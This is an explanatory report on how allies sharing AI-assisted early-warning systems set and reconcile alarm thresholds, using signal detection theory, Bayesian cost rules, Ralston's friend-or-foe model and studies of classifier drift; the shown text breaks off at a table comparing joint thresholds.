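# Who sets the alarm threshold when allies share AI early warning systems

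## What an alarm threshold is and how allies come to share warnings

An early warning system uses sensors and software to detect signs of an attack, such as a missile launch or an aircraft heading for a border, and raises an alarm early enough for people to act. Usually, a program called a threat classifier scores how likely each radar track or other event is to be a threat, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a set level, the alarm threshold. Allies often pool their sensors and warnings, so one country's threshold affects which events another country hears about. They may want different thresholds because the harm from a missed attack or a false alarm differs between countries.

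Suppose that a small, slow object crosses a border. Two allies receive the same radar track and run it through the same classifier, which scores it 55 out of 100. The country on the border has set its alarm threshold at 50, so its sirens sound and its fighters take off. Its neighbour, 400 kilometres back, has set its threshold at 60, so no alarm sounds there. Both systems worked as their owners intended. The object may be an armed drone or a stray balloon, and a score of 55 doesn't show which. This case is hypothetical, but Russia violated Polish airspace in September 2025, and NATO responded with Eastern Sentry, a new military activity on its eastern flank, part of which deals with drones (NATO, 2025).

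### Scores, errors and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard account of decisions like this one. According to Hanover College's online tutorial *Signal Detection Theory*, it grew out of work on communications and radar equipment in the first half of the twentieth century, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s to study how people detect very faint stimuli.

The psychologist Michael Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains the threshold with the example of a foggy street. An observer hears what could be footsteps and sees a faint outline. The brain combines these, and perhaps a trace of perfume, into one quantity, the strength of the evidence. On another night the same person approaches in thicker fog, and the evidence is weaker. The strength of the evidence therefore varies at random, and although it is higher on average when somebody is there, the ranges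 for "somebody" and "nobody" overlap. The observer can only pick a level and answer "yes" when the evidence is above it.

Suppose a radar system gives harmless events (birds, balloons, lost private pilots) an average score of 40 and real threats an average of 60. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of harmless events score between 30 and 50, and about two thirds of threats between 50 and 70. The curves cross at 50. At 55, the curve for threats is about 2.7 times as high as the curve for harmless events. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed evidence is if there is a threat than if there is none. An object that scores 55 may still be more likely to be harmless than a threat, because threats may be very rare.

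A threshold turns these scores into four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the threat is real and a false alarm if the event is harmless. Silence is a miss if the threat is real and a correct silence if the event is harmless. Two rates describe all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, and the rest are correct silences. People often misread the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which can be far larger. Statisticians may call the two rates power and size, as the CBU statistics Wiki's *SignalDetectionTheory* points out, and doctors call the hit rate sensitivity.

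The border country, with its threshold at 50, has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Its neighbour, at 60, has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If a thousand harmless objects fly past, the border country gets about 159 false alarms and the neighbour about 23. If a hundred real threats come, the border country misses 16 and the neighbour 50. Each pair of rates is an operating point. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows every operating point that one classifier can reach, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, to the top right, where the threshold is so low that everything does.

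### A better detector or a different threshold

Moving the threshold slides a system along its curve and trades one kind of error for the other. Nothing about the classifier improves. To get fewer misses and no more false alarms, somebody has to improve the sensor or the software, so that the two sets of scores overlap less. Landy's measure of this is *d′* ("d prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the radar case it is (60 − 40) / 10 = 2. Suppose that engineers build a better classifier that gives real threats an average score of 70 and leaves harmless events as they were, which raises *d′* to 3:

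| Threshold | False-alarm rate (both classifiers) | Hit rate, *d′* = 2 | Hit rate, *d′* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| 55 | 7% | 69% | 93% |
| 60 | 2% | 50% | 84% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 16% | 50% |

At a threshold of 60, the better classifier has the border country's hit rate and the neighbour's false-alarm rate. Allies can easily misunderstand each other when one government asks another for fewer false alarms. It may want a better classifier, which takes money and years, or a higher threshold, which costs nothing today but means more attacks go undetected.

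A maker can also advertise a classifier by the area under its ROC curve, a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. Landy shows that this area equals the chance that an observer shown one threat and one harmless event picks the threat by choosing the one with the higher score. That chance is about 92% for the first classifier in the table and 98% for the better one. The area is a fair summary of skill, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many alarms a crew will hear in a week.

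Skill and threshold can also be estimated from a record of results. In Landy's worked example, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 trials without one, for a hit rate of 0.783 and a false-alarm rate of 0.35. Converting these rates to positions on a standard bell curve gives a skill (*d′*) of 1.17 and a threshold 0.385 standard deviations above the average of the no-signal trials. An ally could therefore use a partner's results in a joint test to estimate the partner's threshold, even if the partner never disclosed it. The method assumes two bell curves of equal width, and real threats may not fit this assumption, particularly if an enemy builds drones that look like birds on radar.

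The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are and on the cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a decision maker considers a missed threat than a false alarm. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means one searched suitcase and an annoyed passenger, while a miss could mean a hijacking. That difference favours a low threshold, but bombs in luggage are rare, which favours a high one. The border country in the opening case has perhaps four minutes between detection and impact, while its neighbour has half an hour to look again, so both can be right about the radar and still disagree about the threshold.

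### What allies can share

The most open arrangement is to share raw sensor data. The best public example comes from AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping floating listening devices called sonobuoys. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2024) that a new algorithm let each country process data from the others' sonobuoys. A country that receives raw data can run its own classifier on it and choose its own threshold. But the data also reveals how well the sender's sensors work. Breaking Defense called sonobuoy data highly sensitive even among these close intelligence partners.

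Allies can instead share scores. The receiver then depends on the sender's classifier but can still set its own alarm threshold. Experimenters get similar flexibility by asking people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A plain yes or no gives them only one operating point, but they can cut the five-point scale in four places and get four operating points from the same answers.

In practice the message is often something between a score and an alarm. One example is SAPIENT, a British standard for connecting sensors to detect drones and other intruders. In *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) explains that each sensor analyses its own raw data and sends only short summaries, such as a track and a classification. In an earlier version of the technical specification, the *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, many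 sensor modules feed a single decision-making module, which needs a fusion rule to turn their outputs into one decision. NATO is adopting SAPIENT as the basis of its own recommended standard for counter-drone systems.

Sharing finished alarms leaves the receiver the least room to judge events for itself. NATO passes alerts and early warning of missile launches to the authorities of each member state, under the air and missile defence policy that its defence ministers endorsed in February 2025 (NATO, 2025). A government can disregard a doubtful alarm or wait for a second source, but it can't recover an event that scored just under the sender's threshold, because the sender never passed it on. In the opening case, if the border country had no radar and relied on its neighbour's alarms, it would never have heard of the object that scored 55.

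Public descriptions of some arrangements don't make clear what kind of data the allies share. On 19 December 2023, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023) announced that the United States, Japan and South Korea had fully activated a system for sharing warning data on North Korean missiles in real time. US Indo-Pacific Command led the work, according to Defense One's *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023). "Warning data" could mean anything from a radar track to a finished alert, and whether Tokyo and Seoul can each apply their own threshold depends on which they receive.

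The closest form of sharing is a common command, which NATO has had for air defence since 1961. National and NATO sensors, command posts and weapons form one network under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the alliance's top military officer. Member states permanently assign NATO the authority to defend them, including in peacetime. The sensors feed command posts such as the air operations centres at Uedem in Germany and Torrejón in Spain, where commanders determine the response, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. All members then rely on the same judgement. NATO also has an agreed vocabulary for labelling a track friendly, suspect or hostile, but two national systems can apply the same label at different scores before the track reaches Uedem.

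These arrangements can coexist, even within one partnership. According to a commentary on AUKUS from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, access rules determine who sees a live feed and who gets a briefing afterwards. A partner that gets only the briefing has no say over any threshold.

### Who can move the threshold

Before allies use a classifier, engineers at the company or laboratory that builds it choose what the scores mean and usually set a default threshold. If partners can neither see that setting nor agree to it, it is an embedded threshold. Dstl's SAPIENT standard covers what components exchange, not how they work inside, and Dstl presents this as a benefit because suppliers can protect their algorithms. That is commercially reasonable and probably necessary to get companies to join. But a sensor that transmits only what Dstl calls "concise, high-value summary messages" has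 already discarded the events it scored too low, and the customer may have no way to find out what the cutoff was.

The maker can also shift the operating point without touching the threshold. Suppose engineers retrain the first classifier in the table and every score rises by five points. The neighbour's threshold is still 60, but it now has the effect that 55 had before. The hit rate rises from 50% to 69% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 7%, although nobody in the command post has changed a setting. Allies already retrain software for one another. In a 2024 trial that the British government described in *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a joint AUKUS team retrained AI models and installed them on drones from each of the three countries.

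An AI warning system may be made in one state and operated by another. In December 2023 British algorithms processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time, as Dstl announced in *Dstl AI success with AUKUS*. The exporting state can also influence the threshold by attaching conditions to what it supplies. The closest public parallel is the March 2026 agreement between the United States and Britain on common data standards for counter-drone equipment. Scher (2026), in *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*, reports that compliance will become a requirement for systems in an American-run marketplace, which the Secretary of the Army hoped to open to as many as 25 countries by that summer. An exporter could add a range of permitted thresholds to such requirements, but it is not publicly known whether any has done so.

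The operating crew can change the threshold only if the manufacturer gave them a control for it. That crew belongs to the receiving country when allies share raw data or scores, and to the sending country when they share finished alarms. Under a common command, the coalition commander sets the threshold for the whole network, but only for tracks that the national systems have passed on.

A national government always decides for itself what follows an alarm, and that is rarely a single act. Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, separates internal alerts and reversible steps in readiness from troop movements that an opponent can see and from commitments to allies. Phua argues that leaders often need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it. A government could sensibly wake its duty officers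 at a score of 45 and launch fighters only at 65. To do that it needs the scores themselves, because a partner that sends only finished alarms has already chosen the threshold.

### AI in allied warning systems in 2026

AI is now part of several of these arrangements. In July 2025 the AUKUS partners ran their jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8 for the first time. The Australian Department of Defence says the software helps crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone. Britain helped write the algorithms but is behind in using them. In June 2026 a minister said the Royal Air Force would fly them "in the future" and was meanwhile learning from its partners' experience (Parallel Parliament, *Boeing P-8*, 2026).

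AUKUS is also moving towards shared command. At a British Army experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, the three countries exchanged sensor data through one command hub in near real time, and the Royal Navy (2026) lists a shared approach to command and control among the year's aims. The experiment also included early versions of an "AI Toolbox", which will let the partners train, retrain and share models quickly, according to a ministerial answer, UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). Quick retraining helps against an enemy that keeps changing its equipment, and it also means operating points will move more often.

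NATO's February 2025 policy mentioned AI only as something the alliance might "potentially" use to combine surveillance data. By November 2026 the alliance had the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines sensor data and detects and tracks objects. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) reports that Maven reached initial operating capability at NATO in 2026 and that all 32 member states have access. Users can add applications from many sources, so one screen could show results from several classifiers, each with its own threshold.

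The German newspaper BILD obtained leaked internal papers on a larger plan, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a mesh of satellites, drones, radars and ground sensors from Finland to Romania. It is meant to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it, which analysts have until now used to check what the drone flagged. The fewer such checks remain, the more depends on the threshold. The Atlantic Council notes that NATO's air defences also operated outside exercises in 2026, against a real threat over the eastern Mediterranean and Türkiye.

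The thresholds of fielded warning systems are mostly secret. Governments announce which aircraft carry the software and how many countries can log in, but they seldom publish a threshold, a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They have good reason, because an attacker who knew the threshold could design a drone or a flight path to score just below it, and anyone who knew both rates could work out how good the sensor is. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the allies know each other's thresholds.

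## The best threshold when attacks are rare

Even a government that shares nothing has to choose a threshold, and statistical decision theory gives a formula for the best one. The formula depends on the cost ratio and the base rate, but not on the quality of the sensor. The base rate is how often real threats occur among the events the system examines.

### The rule for one decision maker

Suppose a track appears and the classifier scores it. If the government raises the alarm and the object is harmless, it bears the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent and the object is a threat, it bears the cost of a miss. Assume that correct outcomes cost nothing. The expected cost of an alarm is then the probability that the object is harmless, given its score, times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of silence is the probability that the object is a threat, given its score, times the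 cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

P(attack | score) / P(no attack | score) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of an attack once the score is known. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that these odds equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the odds beforehand gives the rule:

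likelihood ratio > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If one object in 1,000 is a threat, the odds against a given object being a threat are 999 to 1. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, those odds are multiplied by 1/100, which gives about 10. An alarm is then worth raising only if the evidence is at least about ten times as probable under an attack as without one.

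For the radar classifier in the opening example (harmless objects average 40, threats average 60, standard deviation 10), the best threshold is 50 plus five times the natural logarithm of the required ratio:

| Share of objects that are threats | Cost ratio | Required likelihood ratio | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 84% | 16% |
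| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 38 | 98% | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 61.5 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 61.5 | 44% | 1.6% |

If one object in 10,000 is a threat and a government considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm, its best threshold misses 90% of attacks. Choosing that threshold isn't negligent, because with any lower one the harm from extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching more attacks. A government that finds this miss rate unacceptable either needs a better classifier or has understated how bad it considers a missed attack.

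The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a country's threshold how much worse it treats a miss than a false alarm. The border country's threshold of 50 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, and its neighbour's threshold of 60 to a ratio of about 7.4. If both think that one object in 1,000 is a threat, the border country is acting as though a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and its neighbour as though it were 135 times as bad. Probably neither has calculated this. On the same assumption, the object that scored 55, for which the border country launched its fighters, had about one chance in 370 of being a threat.

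But an ally can't work out a partner's cost ratio from its threshold alone. Several rows of the table share the same threshold, because believing that attacks are ten times more common has the same effect as minding misses ten times more. If a partner's threshold is 50, the ally can't tell whether the partner is more afraid of a miss or has different intelligence about the enemy.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, derive the same rule for medical tests by differentiating the total burden of false positives and false negatives with respect to the cutoff and setting the result to zero. The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the right-hand side of the rule, since the slope at any point is the likelihood ratio there. A better classifier has a curve that stays steep for longer, so the same required ratio gives more hits. With the improved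 classifier from the earlier table (*d′* = 3), a required ratio of 10 gives a hit rate of 77% instead of 44%, and slightly fewer false alarms.

The base rate of attacks may be harder to defend than the cost ratio. The cost ratio is a judgement that a minister can take responsibility for, but the base rate is supposed to be a fact. Cold War missile warning centres recorded false warnings and no attack, so their records can't be used to estimate the base rate. The enemy also chooses when to attack, and may do so just after the defender raises its threshold.

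### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million events there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms for 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so the predictive value, the share of alarms that are real threats, is just under 1%.

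Most people guess far higher. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about it and ignore how common such cases are. In the classic demonstration, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1973, people who read a short personality sketch judged it about equally likely to describe an engineer whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group. Axelsson (2000) gives the classic statement for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which uses the numbers above for a medical test, and admits finding the answer surprising too.

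Axelsson then considers software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. The example is a small network of a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so only 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion. If the software caught all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which many engineers would consider good, about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the hit rate does.

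For the same reason, a detector is nearly always right when it stays silent. In the example with the 99% detector, only one of the 989,902 silences in the million events misses an attack. That record doesn't prove a warning centre's skill, because a centre that never raised an alarm would also be right 99.99% of the time.

Alarms with a predictive value of 1% can still be useful. An alarm from this detector raises the odds of an attack 99-fold, from 1:9,999 to 1:101, so a government that considers a miss more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm should still act on it. But this calculation treats every false alarm as equally bad, and after a hundred in a row the crew may stop responding.

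### Ralston's friend-or-foe model

Few warning thresholds are published, but one worked military example is publicly available. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) applies the rule to identifying aircraft. James Ralston, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, wrote it for the Pentagon's joint air and missile defence organisation. He says the sensor figures are invented, but they are complete enough for a reader to check the calculations by hand.

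An unknown aircraft appears, and four sources give evidence on it. An electronic interrogator sends a coded question that friendly aircraft can answer. A recognition system tries to identify the aircraft without its cooperation. An observer looks at it. A data network supplies whatever other units have reported. For each source, Ralston lists how probable each output is if the aircraft is a friend and if it is hostile, and dividing the two gives a likelihood ratio:

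| Source | Output | If friend | If hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| | no reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Recognition system | friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| | hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| | unknown | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| Observer | friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| | hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| | unknown | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Data network | friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
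| | hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| | unknown | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

An "unknown" reply can be evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In this model, the network returns "unknown" three times as often for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one, because other units know most friendly aircraft.

The outputs can combine in 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 ways, which Ralston calls states. If the sources are independent, the likelihood ratio of a state is the product of its four ratios. The most incriminating state (no reply, and "hostile" from the other three) has a ratio of 2.25 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 270. There are about 10¹⁶ possible rules for labeling the 54 states "hostile" or "friend". Ralston ranks the states by likelihood ratio and labels them "hostile" from the top down to a cutoff, which leaves 55 rules worth considering. Plotted together, these rules form the ROC curve of the whole system.

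Ralston then uses five labels: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". In general, only "hostile" leads straight to an attack on the aircraft. Each boundary between neighbouring labels has its own threshold, which is the ratio of friends to hostiles multiplied by a ratio of harms. The second ratio is the extra harm from putting a friend on the more hostile side of the boundary, divided by the extra harm from putting an enemy on the more friendly side. In Ralston's example, calling a friend "hostile" instead of "unknown-assume enemy" does nine times as much extra harm as calling an enemy "unknown-assume enemy" instead of "hostile". If 90% of unknown aircraft are friends, there are nine friends for each hostile, so the threshold for "hostile" is 9 × 9 = 81.

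| Label | Likelihood ratio needed | Share of friends given it | Share of hostiles given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | above 81 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 6.3 to 81 | 4.4% | 64.7% |
| Unknown evaluated | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Unknown-assume friend | 0.9 to 1.8 | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Friend | below 0.9 | 88.3% | 8.7% |

Only about 13% of true hostiles get the label "hostile", because just two of the 54 states in the sensor table pass the threshold of 81. In both, the aircraft doesn't reply, the observer and the recognition system both identify it as hostile, and the network reports either "hostile" or "unknown". In exchange, about 96% of the aircraft that get the label are enemies. Most of the other hostiles get the label "unknown-assume enemy", so the defenders still watch them closely.

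If friends make up 99% of unknown aircraft, which Ralston suggests might happen a few days into a successful air campaign, there are 99 friends for each hostile and the threshold rises to 99 × 9 = 891. The sensors are unchanged, so the strongest possible evidence is still worth only 270, and "hostile" is never the label with the lowest expected loss, whatever the four sources report. With the same weighting of errors, defenders would stop using the label once friends exceeded about 97% of unknowns. If half the unknowns were hostile, the threshold would fall to 9, and 11 of the 54 states in Ralston's sensor table would pass it. The defenders would then label 56% of hostiles correctly and mislabel 1.6% of friends as hostile.

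Ralston emphasises that the thresholds depend only on the costs and the base rate. Sensor performance determines how the combinations of sensor outputs rank and how much evidence they provide. Ralston adds three more mediocre sources, on whether the aircraft obeys airspace rules, where it took off and whether it has done anything hostile. With these added, defenders who correctly label half of all hostiles mislabel about 0.2% of friends as hostile, down from about 1%. When 99% of aircraft are friends, the threshold stays at 891, but the strongest combination of seven outputs now reaches 9,900, so the defenders can again label an aircraft hostile.

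Military forces have usually written such rules in words. Ralston quotes a typical one: engage only if the observer or the recognition system indicates hostile and neither the interrogator nor the network indicates friend. Applied to the sensor table above, this rule labels about 56% of hostiles and 1.7% of friends as hostile, and it is close to the best rule for a force that meets as many enemies as friends. If 90% of unknowns are friends, more than a fifth of the aircraft it labels hostile are friends. The rule makes sense only for a particular combination of how common enemies are and how bad each kind of error is, but its wording includes neither. Ralston claims that one advantage of the numerical method is that coalition partners could see such assumptions.

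Ralston names most of the method's weak points. Measuring every sensor at every range and angle is impractical, so a panel of experts may have to supply the figures. The network's reports also may not be independent, because they may come from earlier sightings by observers like the one already counted. If the network's "hostile" only repeats what this observer said, it adds no evidence, and the ratio falls from 270 to 67.5, below the threshold of 81. Another option is to fix the permitted error rates instead of the costs, for example at 1% for each kind of mistake, but Ralston finds that mediocre sensors then give no label much of the time.

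### From a likelihood ratio to a learned score

Ralston's thresholds apply to likelihood ratios from a table that a person can inspect. A modern classifier learns from examples and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that may not be a likelihood ratio or a probability. The number can be used as a probability if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that threats make up 20% of the events it scores at 0.2, 70% of those it scores at 0.7, and so on.

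When scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on how bad each type of error is. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) give this rule for medicine in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. If correct outcomes carry no penalty, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r), where r is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. A government that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore raise the alarm at any probability above 1%. The base rate isn't in the formula because a calibrated probability already includes it.

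A classifier that gave every event the average base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless, as Flores and colleagues point out. A single user needs calibrated scores only around its own cutoff. Two allies with cost ratios of 999 and 135 would have cutoffs of 0.1% and about 0.7%, so a classifier that served both would have to be accurate over that whole range. This is hard because, at the bottom of the scale, the classifier has very few real threats to learn from when distinguishing one chance in 1,000 from one in 140.

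A known change in the base rate is easy to correct for. Developers often train classifiers on data with far more threats than the real world contains, to give them enough examples. Suppose half the training events were threats and the classifier scores a new object at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one object in 1,000 is a threat where the system operates, the correct odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. The 2026 guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* works through a hypothetical case in the other direction, where the share of unsafe material reaching a content filter rises to 35%. The filter's probabilities are then too low until somebody applies the same kind of correction.

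This correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that threats and harmless objects look as they did before. Somebody must also know the new base rate. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a threshold fixed on development data landed close to its original place when the mix of cases changed moderately, and the choice between two models mattered much more. But the base rate of hostile aircraft could change by a factor of 100 or more in the first hour of a war.

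The cost-based rule has been tested in software engineering, where a program must decide whether a failed check indicates a real bug or a random glitch. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) sets a threshold from the estimated costs of the two errors and applies it unchanged to a new workload. The threshold performed poorly with raw scores, whose stated probabilities were off by about 34 percentage points on average. Calibrated scores made it usable again, and they typically still did better than raw ones when one of the cost estimates was wrong by a factor of two, which is encouraging if governments can't put an exact number on the cost of a missed attack.

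### When the threshold stays put and the operating point moves

Moving a system to a new theatre can shift its operating point, just as retraining can, even though its settings stay the same. There are no public figures on this for fielded warning systems. The best substitute is breast cancer screening, where, as in early warning, real cases are rare, misses and false alarms do very different amounts of harm, and a miss may take years to discover.

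Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram classifier silently alongside the radiologists at two London screening services. The trial took place in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds chosen on data from around 2016. The classifier flagged 11.3% of women for further tests at the first service and 12.3% at the second, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The area under the ROC curve was still 0.98, so the classifier ranked the images as well as it had on the old data, but its scores had drifted upwards relative to the threshold. Equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the classifier flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

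The team noticed within about two weeks because they were counting recalls. They couldn't yet know which women had cancer, so they compared the classifier's recall rate with the radiologists' and raised the threshold. The classifier's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10% at the second, still more than twice the radiologists' rate. A warning centre could count its alarms in the same way, but it may have no second reader to compare them with. If alarms rose, the centre couldn't tell from the count alone whether the classifier had drifted or the enemy had become more active.

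Retraining can have a similar effect. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 Norwegian examinations through two versions of a commercial product that scores each examination from 1 to 10. If a score of 10 counts as an alarm, the old version caught 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new one caught 93.5%. The share of cancer-free examinations that scored 10 rose from about 9.6% to 10.1%. Most hospitals would welcome that trade, and the update did improve the classifier. But a clinic that had chosen 10 as its threshold would have moved to a new operating point as soon as it installed the update. The new version also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%, so a clinic that used the classifier to check its radiologists would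 find that it flagged more of the women they had recalled by mistake.

In these hospital cases, either moving the threshold largely repairs the damage or no repair is needed. The problem is harder when conditions make the classifier itself less accurate. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, studied this using real radar echoes from the sea off Yantai in China. The recordings cover three days in November 2022, in 71 batches roughly an hour apart, while the sea ranged from fairly calm to rough. They trained each of eight detectors on one batch and tested it on the other 70. An operator who doesn't know the true answers might estimate a detector's error rate from its average confidence. On the simplest task, telling targets from clutter, these estimates were wrong by 32 percentage points on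 average, in a measure that gives easy and hard conditions equal weight. They were mostly too low, and worst where the detector was failing badly, because the detectors were making mistakes with high confidence.

Zang and colleagues propose a better check, which compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of targets and clutter in the training data and treats a mismatch as a sign of error. This cut the average gap from 32 points to about 2. But the check assumes that targets are as common in the new conditions as in training, and a warning system can't rely on that just before an attack. If many more real threats appeared, the check would flag the increase in correct detections as a malfunction.

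*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of cameras for self-driving cars that suggest which kind of error to expect. In one, a detector that kept its thresholds in an unfamiliar set of road scenes erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores on foggy images, but the detector still located objects less accurately. So a crew in a new theatre might hear fewer alarms and be pleased, even though some of the missing alarms would have warned of real threats.

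One practical response is to tie the threshold to the false-alarm rate, which the owner can measure. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a Cisco paper about cyber attacks, starts from the observation that attacks change quickly while ordinary traffic changes slowly. After each retraining, Berlin's method converts the new model's scores to a fixed scale of false-alarm rates. A score of 0.5 always means that one harmless event in 1,000 scores that high, and 0.7 means one in 10,000. In a test on credit-card fraud, the actual false-alarm rate was within 2.3% of the intended rate when the intended rate was between 10% and 0.1%, and about 7% off when it was 0.01%.

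In warning systems, a scale like this would let an ally retrain its model without silently changing how often its partners hear false alarms. Someone would have to refit the scale in each new theatre, because the birds, weather and civilian traffic differ. The scale also needs a lot of data. If one event in 10,000 is an attack and the system detects 99% of attacks, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.01% for half its alarms to be real. By Berlin's formula, confirming a rate that low to within a quarter of its value takes 640,000 harmless events.

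A government can collect radar tracks of harmless objects in peacetime, but even a large number of them won't help it measure the hit rate. Confirming a hit rate of 84% to within five percentage points would take about 215 real threats. Test flights with the government's own drones can substitute for real threats only to the extent that the enemy's drones look the same on radar.

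## Combining alarms when allies weigh errors differently

Suppose two allies use the better classifier from the first section, whose scores average 40 for harmless events and 70 for threats (*d′* = 3). One event in 10,000 is an attack. Ally A, near the border, considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Ally B, farther away, considers it as bad as 20 false alarms.

Under the threshold formula, A should raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10, which corresponds to a score of 62.7. B should wait until the ratio exceeds 9,999 / 20, or about 500, which corresponds to a score of 75.7. In a million events, 100 of which are attacks, A's threshold catches 77 attacks and raises about 11,700 false alarms, while B's catches 28 and raises about 180.

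### Adding up two countries' costs

If each ally acts only for itself, each can keep its own threshold. They need a common one when a single alarm commits them both, for example when a shared command launches fighters from both countries. An obvious proposal is to choose the threshold that minimizes their total expected loss. The required likelihood ratio is then 9,999 times the two allies' combined loss from a false alarm, divided by their combined loss from a miss.

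The planners need a common unit to add the costs, and the cost ratios don't provide one. If they count each ally's false alarm as one unit, a false alarm costs 2 in total and a miss costs 1,000 + 20 = 1,020. The joint threshold is then a ratio of about 20. If they count each ally's miss as one unit, a miss costs 2 in total and a false alarm costs 1/1,000 + 1/20 = 0.051. The joint threshold is then about 255. Both calculations give the allies equal standing and use the cost ratios they stated.

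| Threshold (likelihood ratio) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best (10) | 77% | 1.2% | 34,900 | 12,100 |
| Joint, equal false alarms (20) | 69% | 0.64% | 36,900 | 7,000 |
| Joint, equal misses (255) | 36% | 0.041% | 64,000 | 1,680 |
| B's best (500) | 28% | 0.018% | 71,800 | 1,610 |
| No alarms at all | 0% | 0% | 100,000 | 2,000 |

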